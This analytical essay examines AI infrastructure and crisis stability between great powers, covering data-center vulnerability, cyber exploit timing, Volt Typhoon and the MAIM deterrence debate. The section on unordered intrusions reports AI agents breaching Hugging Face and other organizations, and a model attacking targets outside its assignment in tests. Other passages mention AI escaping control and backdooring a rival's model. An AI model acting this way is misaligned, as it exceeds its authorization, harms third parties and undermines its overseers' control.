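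Developers have a reason to keep few copies of a model, because a spy could steal it from any place that holds one. They do not usually disclose how many copies they keep or where. Copies help only if the owner makes them before the attack. After Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, most customers recovered from backups or copies in other regions, but data that existed only at two of the damaged sites was lost, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

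The owner of a surviving copy of a model also needs chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI chips, and companies already let others use whole clusters. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, a 340-megawatt site that SpaceXAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Companies can also convert older buildings. Meta began Prometheus in 2017 as a conventional data center and changed its plans in early 2025, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports.

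This reserve of chips would be less useful in a war than it looks in peacetime. Other customers already use most of the chips, so the government or the developer would have to displace those customers. A model running on Amazon's Trainium chips may need weeks of software work before it runs well on Nvidia's. Still, an attacker cannot assume that destroying one cluster will disable a model until the cluster is rebuilt.

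Hidden facilities add to the attacker's doubts. Epoch's searches often miss sites below about 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. Hiding a gigawatt site is much harder, since even an underground one would need heavy power lines and a way to release heat. A government could more plausibly hide enough chips to run a finished model than enough to train the next one.

### How far distributed training has come

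Training a model at several distant sites would remove the single building whose loss could end the run. In the usual method, all the chips compare results after every step, so they need very fast connections, and one failed chip can stall everything. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train alone for H steps before it reports how far its copy of the model has moved. If θ is the shared model at the last exchange and θₘ is the copy at site m afterwards, the average change over M sites is

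Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

A coordinating program uses Δ to update the shared model and sends the updated model back to the sites. Because the sites exchange results only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. Early versions of this method still made every site wait for the slowest one.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version that removes this wait. The coordinator proceeds once a minimum number of sites have sent their updates. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and a site that drops out receives the updates it missed when it returns. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of two to five gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests, training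 continued after whole groups of chips dropped out. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for the usual method.

The best figures for resilience come from simulations. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group that could shrink to exclude failed chips spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, while sixteen independent groups spent 86 percent. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The simulated failures were also scattered, and the chips came back after a delay, whereas a missile would permanently destroy thousands at once. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier training run could survive such a loss.

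Spreading a training run across several data centers would reduce what an attacker gains by destroying one of them. Suppose a run has six months left and uses eight equal sites. Destroying one removes an eighth of the computing capacity, so the rest of the run takes about a seventh longer, adding roughly 26 days. The attacker would have to destroy four sites to double the remaining time. The system that coordinates the sites is a possible weak point, though the owner could keep a spare at another site.

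Developers were already moving toward training across multiple data centers. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had plans to train across several campuses. But one large site is simpler to run. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometers, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

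A network of volunteers or small companies training over the internet would be harder still to bomb. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such efforts are growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at frontier scale, but are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Distributed training helps a country use the chips it has, but would not replace chips destroyed in an attack. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that it could combine European clusters that are too small for frontier training on their own, but would add no chips.

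### Private owners, third countries and shared buildings

The companies that own most AI clusters choose sites for cheap power, fast permits and low building costs. They have less reason than a government to pay for protection against a war that may never happen. Rough points out that the US military has no complete plan for operating with infrastructure that private firms own and run. An attacker may not know who is using a data center, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

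Many AI data centers are in countries that might not be part of the conflict. American and Chinese firms have both invested heavily in data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly and think Beijing would more likely press the Malaysian government to cut off American firms. A missile strike on Johor would also be an attack on Malaysia and could bring it into the conflict. Data centers in the Gulf are more exposed because Iranian drones can reach them. Companies are building new AI data centers in southern Taiwan, and Vogt and Kollars suggest that Chinese forces might try to capture them intact.

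Civilian and military work can also share servers. China is planning more than 300 data centers that explicitly combine the two, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and the Pentagon's cloud program creates a similar overlap in the United States. Because of this entanglement, an attack meant to slow a navy's image analysis could also stop payments and block access to hospital records, and the victim might take it for an attack on its society. An attacker trying to hurt a company could also disable a military system it did not know was there.

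### The law on attacking data centers

The law of war has no special category for a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker must also take precautions to limit civilian harm, and must refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

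A cluster used to find targets for a navy in wartime probably passes both tests. A commercial training cluster is much harder to justify as a target, even if the model might one day have military uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the protocol rules out attacks that offer only a potential or indeterminate advantage. The preventive case for striking a data center is therefore also the weakest legally. If no war has begun, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

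Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count damage to the civilian part of a shared building, while some states and scholars count only harm to people and property outside the target. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports its experts' majority view that data is not a legal "object," so deleting civilian records would not by itself break the rule against attacking civilian objects. The ICRC has objected that this would leave essential civilian data with too little protection. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and considers a broader range of targets lawful, including some that sustain a war economy.

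Rough asks whether a preemptive cyberattack on a Chinese data center that trains military AI would be an act of war or a proportionate response, and finds no settled answer. In a crisis, an attacker could therefore sincerely believe its target was lawful and limited while the victim saw an illegal attack on civilian property.

### Chip plants in Taiwan

Chip production is far more concentrated than the data centers that use the chips. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and one company there, TSMC, earns 70 percent of global contract chipmaking revenue. Nvidia is one of TSMC's customers. No single data center has close to a comparable share of the world's AI computing.

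Losing TSMC's plants in Taiwan would leave installed chips running but stop most of the growth in AI compute. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. Replacement plants would take years to build and need engineers with rare skills. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production remains in Taiwan.

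It is unclear whether China or the United States would lose more if a war halted chip production in Taiwan. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and that China could not easily recreate it, so everyone would lose Taiwanese production while China's own plants would be less affected. Epoch, however, estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as America's. The post concerns the supply of AI chips, while Epoch's estimate concerns the whole economy's dependence on chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a halt in Taiwanese production could narrow the gap in new AI chips even if it badly damaged Chinese industry.

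A government that feared losing the AI race might see a preventive reason to destroy or blockade Taiwan's AI chip plants. It would have little reason to strike them preemptively, because destroying them would not weaken an attack expected within days. But a crisis over Taiwan would endanger the plants regardless of what either side thought about AI, and a commander aiming at a nearby port or power station could unintentionally disrupt the world's supply of AI chips.

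## Why cyber tools may be used early, and why intrusions alarm rivals

In the threshold formula for a preemptive strike, a government is more inclined to attack if it thinks its rival is likely to strike or if it would lose a lot by waiting. Cyber tools can affect both. A government stands to lose more by waiting if its access to a rival's network may soon disappear, and it may think an attack is more likely if it finds the rival's hackers inside a port's computers.

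### How a cyber capability perishes

A government can parade a missile and test it over the ocean without making the design less effective. If it showed a rival the software flaw it planned to use, the rival's engineers would fix the flaw. A government therefore usually cannot threaten a rival with an exploit as it can with a missile.

A cyber tool can stop working even if it is kept secret. The software's maker may find and patch the flaw the tool exploits, or remove it unknowingly while rewriting the code. The target may replace a server or change its passwords. Using the tool also exposes it, because the victim can study the intruder's code and warn others.

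Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to do harm is so temporary. How long one lasts depends partly on the flaw it exploits, the access it relies on and its payload (the code that does the damage), and partly on the skill of the attacker and the defender. Smeets concludes that this short lifespan favors great powers, which can keep replacing what they lose, and that it may help explain why cyberweapons have had little deterrent effect.

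### How long exploits last

The best historical baseline for how long zero-day exploits last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits from a single source, spanning 2002 to 2016. The study estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the features examined, such as the type of flaw or the platform it affected, reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

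In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the private collection. Over 90 days, the figure was under 1 percent. These numbers count only flaws that became public, so they do not measure how often two rival governments secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about secret rediscovery by an adversary.

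Other evidence suggests that exploits have shorter lives. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the exploits in RAND's collection that came from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average, and that one exploit seller put the typical life closer to one year. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, examined 233 publicly recorded flaws and measured the time from the last major software update before a flaw's discovery to the release of a patch.

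| Product | Flaws | Median days | Mean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers and connected devices | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |
| Business network infrastructure | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 |
| Mobile phones | 20 | 91 | 132 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Desktop software | 98 | 63 | 126 |

These times probably understate how long a government's best exploits last, because the sample leaves out flaws that are still secret. Some of the groups are very small. But the differences between products matter in a crisis, because an attacker trying to disrupt a port or a power company may need exploits for routers and industrial equipment more than for desktop software. Tierney and colleagues roughly estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working at all times would cost the Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million over five years.

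### When to use a tool that may not last

A government that holds such a tool has to decide whether today's opportunity justifies the risk of losing the tool. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) modeled this decision in *Timing of cyber conflict*. Each year the holder sees how much is at stake and either uses the tool or saves it. Stealth, S (not the S in the threshold formula), is the probability that the tool will still work next year if it is used now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if it is saved. The discount factor, w, is how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff today.

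The holder chooses a threshold, T, and uses the tool whenever the stakes are at least that high. If r is the probability that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G is the average stakes when they do, the tool is worth

V = rG / [(1 − wP) + rw(P − S)]

The holder of a cyber tool can use it often if the threshold for use is low, but mostly for small gains. Raising the threshold saves the tool for important occasions, but the tool may stop working before one arrives.

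Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9 and S is 0.3. The table shows the value of a durable tool and a perishable one at each threshold.

| Use the tool when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.98 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 | 5.31 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 4.48 |
| 4 | **5.90** | 3.91 |
| 5 | 5.69 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 4.55 | 1.72 |

The holder of the durable tool does best by waiting for stakes of 4 or more. The holder of the perishable tool does best by using it at any stakes, though waiting for stakes of 2 or more is almost as good. Using a tool reduces its expected future value by w(P − S)V. This loss is about 3.6 for the durable tool, so only a roll of 4 or more justifies using it. For the perishable tool, the loss is about 0.9, which is less than the lowest roll.

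If the risk of loss is constant, RAND's average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87. With that persistence and the other numbers unchanged, the best threshold would be 3.

Greater stealth lowers the threshold for using a tool, because a holder who expects the tool to survive being used has less reason to save it. The chance of rare but very large stakes raises the threshold. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 16 for the durable tool and 4 for the perishable one. A war over Taiwan would matter far more to either government than an ordinary year of spying, so both have reason to save some of their best tools for it.

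Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with real decisions. Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-day exploits, any of which might have been discovered. It was also very stealthy, avoiding detection for 17 months. The model predicts that such a tool will be used early, and apparently it was. China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 was not a cyber operation, but it also involved a choice of when to use a temporary advantage. China's near-monopoly could have lasted for years, but once China used it, Japan and others invested in new sources. Axelrod and Iliev thought China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute. These cases illustrate the model but do not really test it, since nobody knows what values the governments would have given to S, P or the stakes.

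### Why a crisis is more dangerous than ordinary ageing

Using a tool at low stakes often means spying with it, which is very different from starting a war. The model also leaves out what the rival might do in return. Its periods last a year, while a crisis may last two weeks. Even a tool with a persistence of 0.5, meaning a 50 percent chance of lasting the year, has less than a 3 percent chance of failing in two weeks if the risk is constant. At RAND's average life, the chance is about half a percent.

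Routine patching is therefore a weak reason to attack during a crisis. The crisis itself is a greater danger to footholds, because defenders may search their networks, disconnect important systems or change how they operate. If the rival strikes first, it may also cut its networks off from the outside, which would eliminate many footholds at once.

In the first case in the earlier table, the government's threshold was 80 percent. If the government would also lose footholds worth 20 on the same invented scale by waiting, its threshold would fall to 57 percent. This assumes that the footholds would be useful in a first strike and that the government could not replace them in time.

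A government that buys its exploits has another reason to use them early. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* explains that a seller may offer the same exploit to several clients. Any client could expose it by using it carelessly, so each has an incentive to use it before the others do.

### What AI changes

AI models can find flaws in software much faster than human researchers, and both attackers and defenders can use these models. In their discussion of the market for zero-day exploits, Axelrod and Iliev predicted that as more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to find the one a government is saving. A saved exploit is then less likely to still work later, so the government has reason to use it sooner.

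But a government with better models can also replace a lost exploit more easily. In ordinary times, it can use its tools more freely because losing one matters less. If the holder of the durable tool in the die example has a four-in-five chance of replacing it within a year if it fails, its best threshold falls from 4 to 2, with 3 almost as good. But in a crisis, replacements reduce the pressure to strike before the tools are gone. If the government in the previous example could replace four-fifths of its threatened footholds in time, its threshold for a preemptive strike would rise from 57 percent to 74 percent.

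Gaining access in time is difficult. Once the researchers Ablon and Bogart studied had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, though they built almost a third of their exploits within a week. AI may shorten this. But getting into the right network may also require stolen passwords, knowledge of unfamiliar equipment and weeks of careful exploration.

Recent tests suggest that AI models are improving quickly at this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, as progress on its cyber tasks outpaced the earlier trend. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The 2025 version of its safety framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown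 flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Neither the tests nor OpenAI's rating measures how long governments' exploits now last.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the software's owners install a fix. Axelrod and Iliev cited research showing that about 30 percent of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month. Tierney and colleagues found that makers of mobile phone software issued minor updates every 20 days on average, while makers of industrial control systems issued them every 178 days. If these gaps persist, AI could shorten the life of exploits for phones and browsers much more than that of exploits for the equipment that runs ports and power stations. Footholds in that equipment, which are the most useful in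 a war, might then last the longest.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer on whether it will favor attackers or defenders. Crisis stability depends largely on whether defenders can remove intruders faster than attackers can replace their access. A defender that suddenly became much better at finding footholds would be safer in the long run, but a rival that expected this might feel pressure to use its footholds before losing them.

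### Spying that looks like preparation for war

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm or take other steps that threaten the first state. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. The dilemma is worst when a state cannot tell whether another state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

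Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* argues that hacking creates this problem because governments break into foreign networks for both attack and defense. A state that wants the ability to disrupt a rival's power grid in a war has to get in well beforehand, learn how the equipment works and keep its access. But a state worried about foreign hackers also has a reason to break into their computers, where it may learn whom they plan to attack next. As a review in Lawfare summarizes the argument, states see intrusions into their own networks as threatening even though they have both offensive and defensive reasons to enter foreign ones.

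In one example from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency gained access to computers that Chinese operators were using to break into other networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The agency collected information about the operators, their tools, and their past victims and future targets. American officials could see this as defense, but if Chinese officials had found the intrusion, they could reasonably have seen it as preparation to disable China's cyber forces.

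Better technical analysis may not show whether an intrusion is meant for spying or sabotage. Danielle Jablanski, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that reconnaissance often differs from an attack only in the operator's intent. A spy who has mapped a network and can move around in it has already done much of the work a saboteur would need.

Constant spying makes each discovered intrusion weaker evidence of a coming attack. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is preparing an attack at 10 percent and then finds Chinese hackers in a military supply system. If Washington would find them there 90 percent of the time when Beijing was preparing an attack and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, its estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If the second figure were 10 percent, its estimate should rise to 50 percent. The danger is greater when officials find something unusual,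 such as code that can destroy equipment or an intruder in a system with little intelligence value.

### Volt Typhoon and the problem of hidden footholds

The best-known case of pre-positioned access is the series of intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. Microsoft publicly identified the group in 2023. In a joint advisory in February 2024, American cybersecurity and intelligence agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including in Guam, where the United States has major military bases, and had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

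The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. Water companies, for example, have few secrets that a foreign government would want. China denied involvement, but in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American officials there took the remarks as an admission and a warning.

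China's apparent restraint fits the timing model. Access that can survive for five years has high persistence, and sabotaging a port would probably reveal the access, so its owner should save it for very high stakes. But the footholds would be most useful early in a war, while American forces were still loading ships and moving toward Taiwan. A Chinese commander would want to use them before or soon after the first shots, and would also worry that American defenders were looking for them.

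Discovering intruders does not necessarily end their access. Many of the routers the group used to hide its activity were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such products "immortal" because the makers will never patch them. In a crisis, American officials might know that the intruders had been in some networks, suspect that they were still in others, and be unable to tell how much damage the intruders could do.

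### Entanglement with military and nuclear systems

Entanglement can make an intrusion more alarming, especially if it affects nuclear forces. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines this problem for nuclear command and control. For example, satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also help defend against conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a non-nuclear reason to attack them.

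Acton's *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) identifies new ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack. The state could mistake spying for an attack, code could accidentally spread from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or the state could blame the wrong government for a third party's operation.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2017) describes a different danger, which comes from secrecy. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, but a government that has found a way into a rival's nuclear command system has to keep it secret, or the rival will close it. The government with access may take more risks because it expects the rival's missiles to fail, while the rival may stand firm because it expects them to work. In Powell's models, a government backs down because it expects terrible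 retaliation, so hidden access could remove the fear that keeps a crisis from becoming a war. A later wargame tested how players respond to such vulnerabilities.

The problem extends to conventional forces. Schneider (2019), in *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, argues that digital technology can make an army much more effective but also dependent on networks that an enemy could disrupt. Such dependence gives the enemy a reason to attack the networks first, and gives the army a reason to use its advantage before losing it. A navy that relied on an AI cluster to find enemy ships could face this problem unless it regularly trained with the system switched off.

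### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents broke into networks without instructions from any government. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer.

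In controlled tests, agents may also attack targets outside their instructions. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

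Such incidents make attribution harder. Investigators usually try to establish which computers an attack came from and who controls them. If an AI agent running in an American data center entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might correctly trace it to an American company and still be wrong to conclude that Washington had ordered the intrusion. Washington could truthfully deny ordering it, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the denial, because Washington could say the same about an operation it had ordered.

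The agents' owner may not know what happened either. The attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. In a crisis, a government might have to decide how to respond before the company could explain what its system had done. The incidents described here did not involve a rival's military, and the companies eventually disclosed them. A similar intrusion during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much more dangerous.

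### Why cyber tools may give little reason to strike first

Much of this argument assumes that cyberattacks work well enough for a government to rely on them. *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview, notes that past cyber operations often look messier and less successful on closer inspection than they did in the press. The Cato Institute calls the idea that cyber offense is easy and effective a "dangerous myth". A planner who does not know whether an attack will delay enemy ships for an hour or a week cannot confidently plan a first strike that depends on it.

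Cyberattacks that cause serious physical damage take a long time to prepare, because the attacker must understand the target's specific equipment and how its operators will respond. A government that had not prepared before a crisis would gain little by rushing, and one that had prepared might still find that the target had changed its systems since the last reconnaissance.

Victims also often recover quickly. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and Axelrod and Iliev estimated the total delay at about six months. In 2012, Iranian hackers damaged 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but cleanup took only a few days, and the hackers did not reach the company's critical infrastructure, which was on separate networks. Even a few days could matter if a war depended on which side reached Taiwan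 first, but an attacker would need to follow up with ships or missiles before the victim recovered.

Losing one exploit may not matter much. Ablon and Bogart note that most attacks use known flaws, and that a serious attacker can nearly always obtain an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. The pressure to use a cyber capability before losing it is therefore probably strongest for rare access to a particular military or industrial network, and weak for exploits in general.

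A victim can also deal with an intruder without attacking the government that sent it. The United States could protect itself from exposed Soviet bombers only by destroying them or preparing to survive their attack, but it can respond to an intrusion into a port's network by disconnecting computers, replacing equipment or loading ships by hand. These measures are slow and expensive, and the intruder's government may see them as preparation for war. But they do not kill anyone, and officials who have practiced them before a crisis have much less reason to fire first when they discover an intruder.

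## The proposal to deter AI breakthroughs by threatening sabotage

Disconnecting computers may deal with an intruder, but it does nothing for a government that fears what a rival's AI will become, because that danger is growing in the rival's own data centers. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to make that fear a source of stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Their argument has four steps:

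1. A state with a large enough lead in AI could threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can see such a lead coming.
3. They can disable the project before it succeeds.
4. Every government knows this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of ways to stop a rival's AI project. A government would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. It could then turn to covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed insiders spoil the training so that the model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next step is kinetic attacks on the data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

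"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as the situation the great powers are already in and as one they should preserve, with help from measures such as inspections. A critic can therefore accept that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another's AI and still deny that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

### An attack before the danger arrives

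MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit. But MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference, calling MAIM "preemption" and comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. In scholars' stricter terms it is prevention, because the danger is what the rival's AI may later make possible.

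A government with second-strike capability can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance by waiting. Once the rival's project succeeds, the new AI might defend the data centers against hackers or give its owner weapons that make any attack too dangerous.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and both sides understand what will follow. The victim's forces will very probably survive, their counterattack will very probably succeed, and the weapons do not launch themselves. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks the first four features and may lack the other three.

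Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM as if it relied on retaliation, which it does not. A developer who expects someone to ruin its training run has less reason to start, even if it could never identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though reality has often not fully matched its assumptions.

That answers part of the objection about attribution. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Deniable sabotage cannot easily serve as that warning, because American engineers might mistake it for a software bug or blame Russia for what China had done.

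### How large a lead would have to be

The fear behind MAIM depends more on the gap between rivals than on the absolute level of AI. If China could match each American model within a few months, Washington might never have time to turn its lead into military dominance. Wildeford and Delaney noted that China was only about six months behind in 2025. China might also steal the weights of a model it could not build. Fearon argued that even a large lead might not overcome well-protected nuclear forces.

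Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will affect deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer by pointing to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds a better one. If research sped up enough, a six-month lead could amount to many years of progress at today's pace. They note that most leading AI companies are planning for this, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. A defender of MAIM, in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that stealing a model's weights also sabotages a rival's bid, because it shrinks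 the rival's lead.

Governments could also fear a recursion that nobody controls. If an American system escaped its developers' control, it would endanger both China and America's allies, even if Washington had no hostile plans. A promise not to misuse the technology would not remove this fear.

The first premise requires Beijing to share the fear, whether or not it is justified. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. His doubts are partly about whether China would recognize the danger, since he thinks influential people there are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the breakthrough might surprise them.

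### The observability problem

Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show how good the model inside it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies four difficulties a government faces in judging a rival's progress.

Chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to a rival's AI progress, because better algorithms or data can produce a major advance without more of either. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model developed far more cheaply than leading American ones. Progress may also come faster than intelligence agencies can collect and interpret evidence, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress has often learned enough to copy it, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

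Arnold expects both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, suspect a secret project, and prepare to sabotage it when China was only building a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design until China had pulled ahead. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

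A small calculation shows how much evidence a frightened government would demand. Let L be what it would lose if it failed to stop a real breakthrough and W the cost of attacking, whether or not the alarm was real. Let s be the probability that an attack would stop a real breakthrough, and b the government's estimate that the breakthrough is real. Attacking is better than waiting if

b > W / (sL)

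Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100, W is 20 and sabotage always works. The government would attack if it thought the breakthrough was more than 20 percent likely. If sabotage worked only half the time, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. If the prospect of retaliation also raised W to 60, the government would not attack even if it were certain of the breakthrough. But if it thought losing the race would be ten times as bad, raising L to 1,000, it would attack at any likelihood above 12 percent, even with W still at 60 and sabotage still working only half the time. Leaders who are more convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence would therefore act on weaker evidence.

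Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think the proposal would reduce the dangers, because governments that already threaten one another's projects have a reason to accept inspections.

The danger exists without MAIM, but a threat of sabotage could also make a rival's progress harder to observe. A developer who expects an attack when its model becomes good enough has a reason to understate its results and hide its best work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points to a related circularity. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But Abecassis argues that a state cannot credibly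 threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through those inspections. It would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, which would be a much more aggressive policy.

### Delay or denial

A state could successfully sabotage a project without stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild, move the training elsewhere or put it underground. Abecassis adds that developers would probably notice interference during training and go back to a saved version. In the tabletop exercises he had seen by early 2025, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never halted them.

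Hendrycks and Khoja think these defenses are harder than they sound. An underground site is difficult to cool, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that stopped to protect everything would also fall behind competitors that did not. Delaney suggests another method of sabotage, inserting hidden malicious code into a rival's model or merely claiming to have done so. If American commanders no longer trusted their best model, it would be less useful to them in a war even though every chip still worked.

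How long a delay needs to be depends on what happens during it. A six-month delay might let China catch up if its developers were six months behind. If they were three years behind, the delay would achieve much less unless the two governments used it to negotiate, and China might have to attack again whenever the Americans recovered. Each new attack would be harder because the defenders would have learned from the last one.

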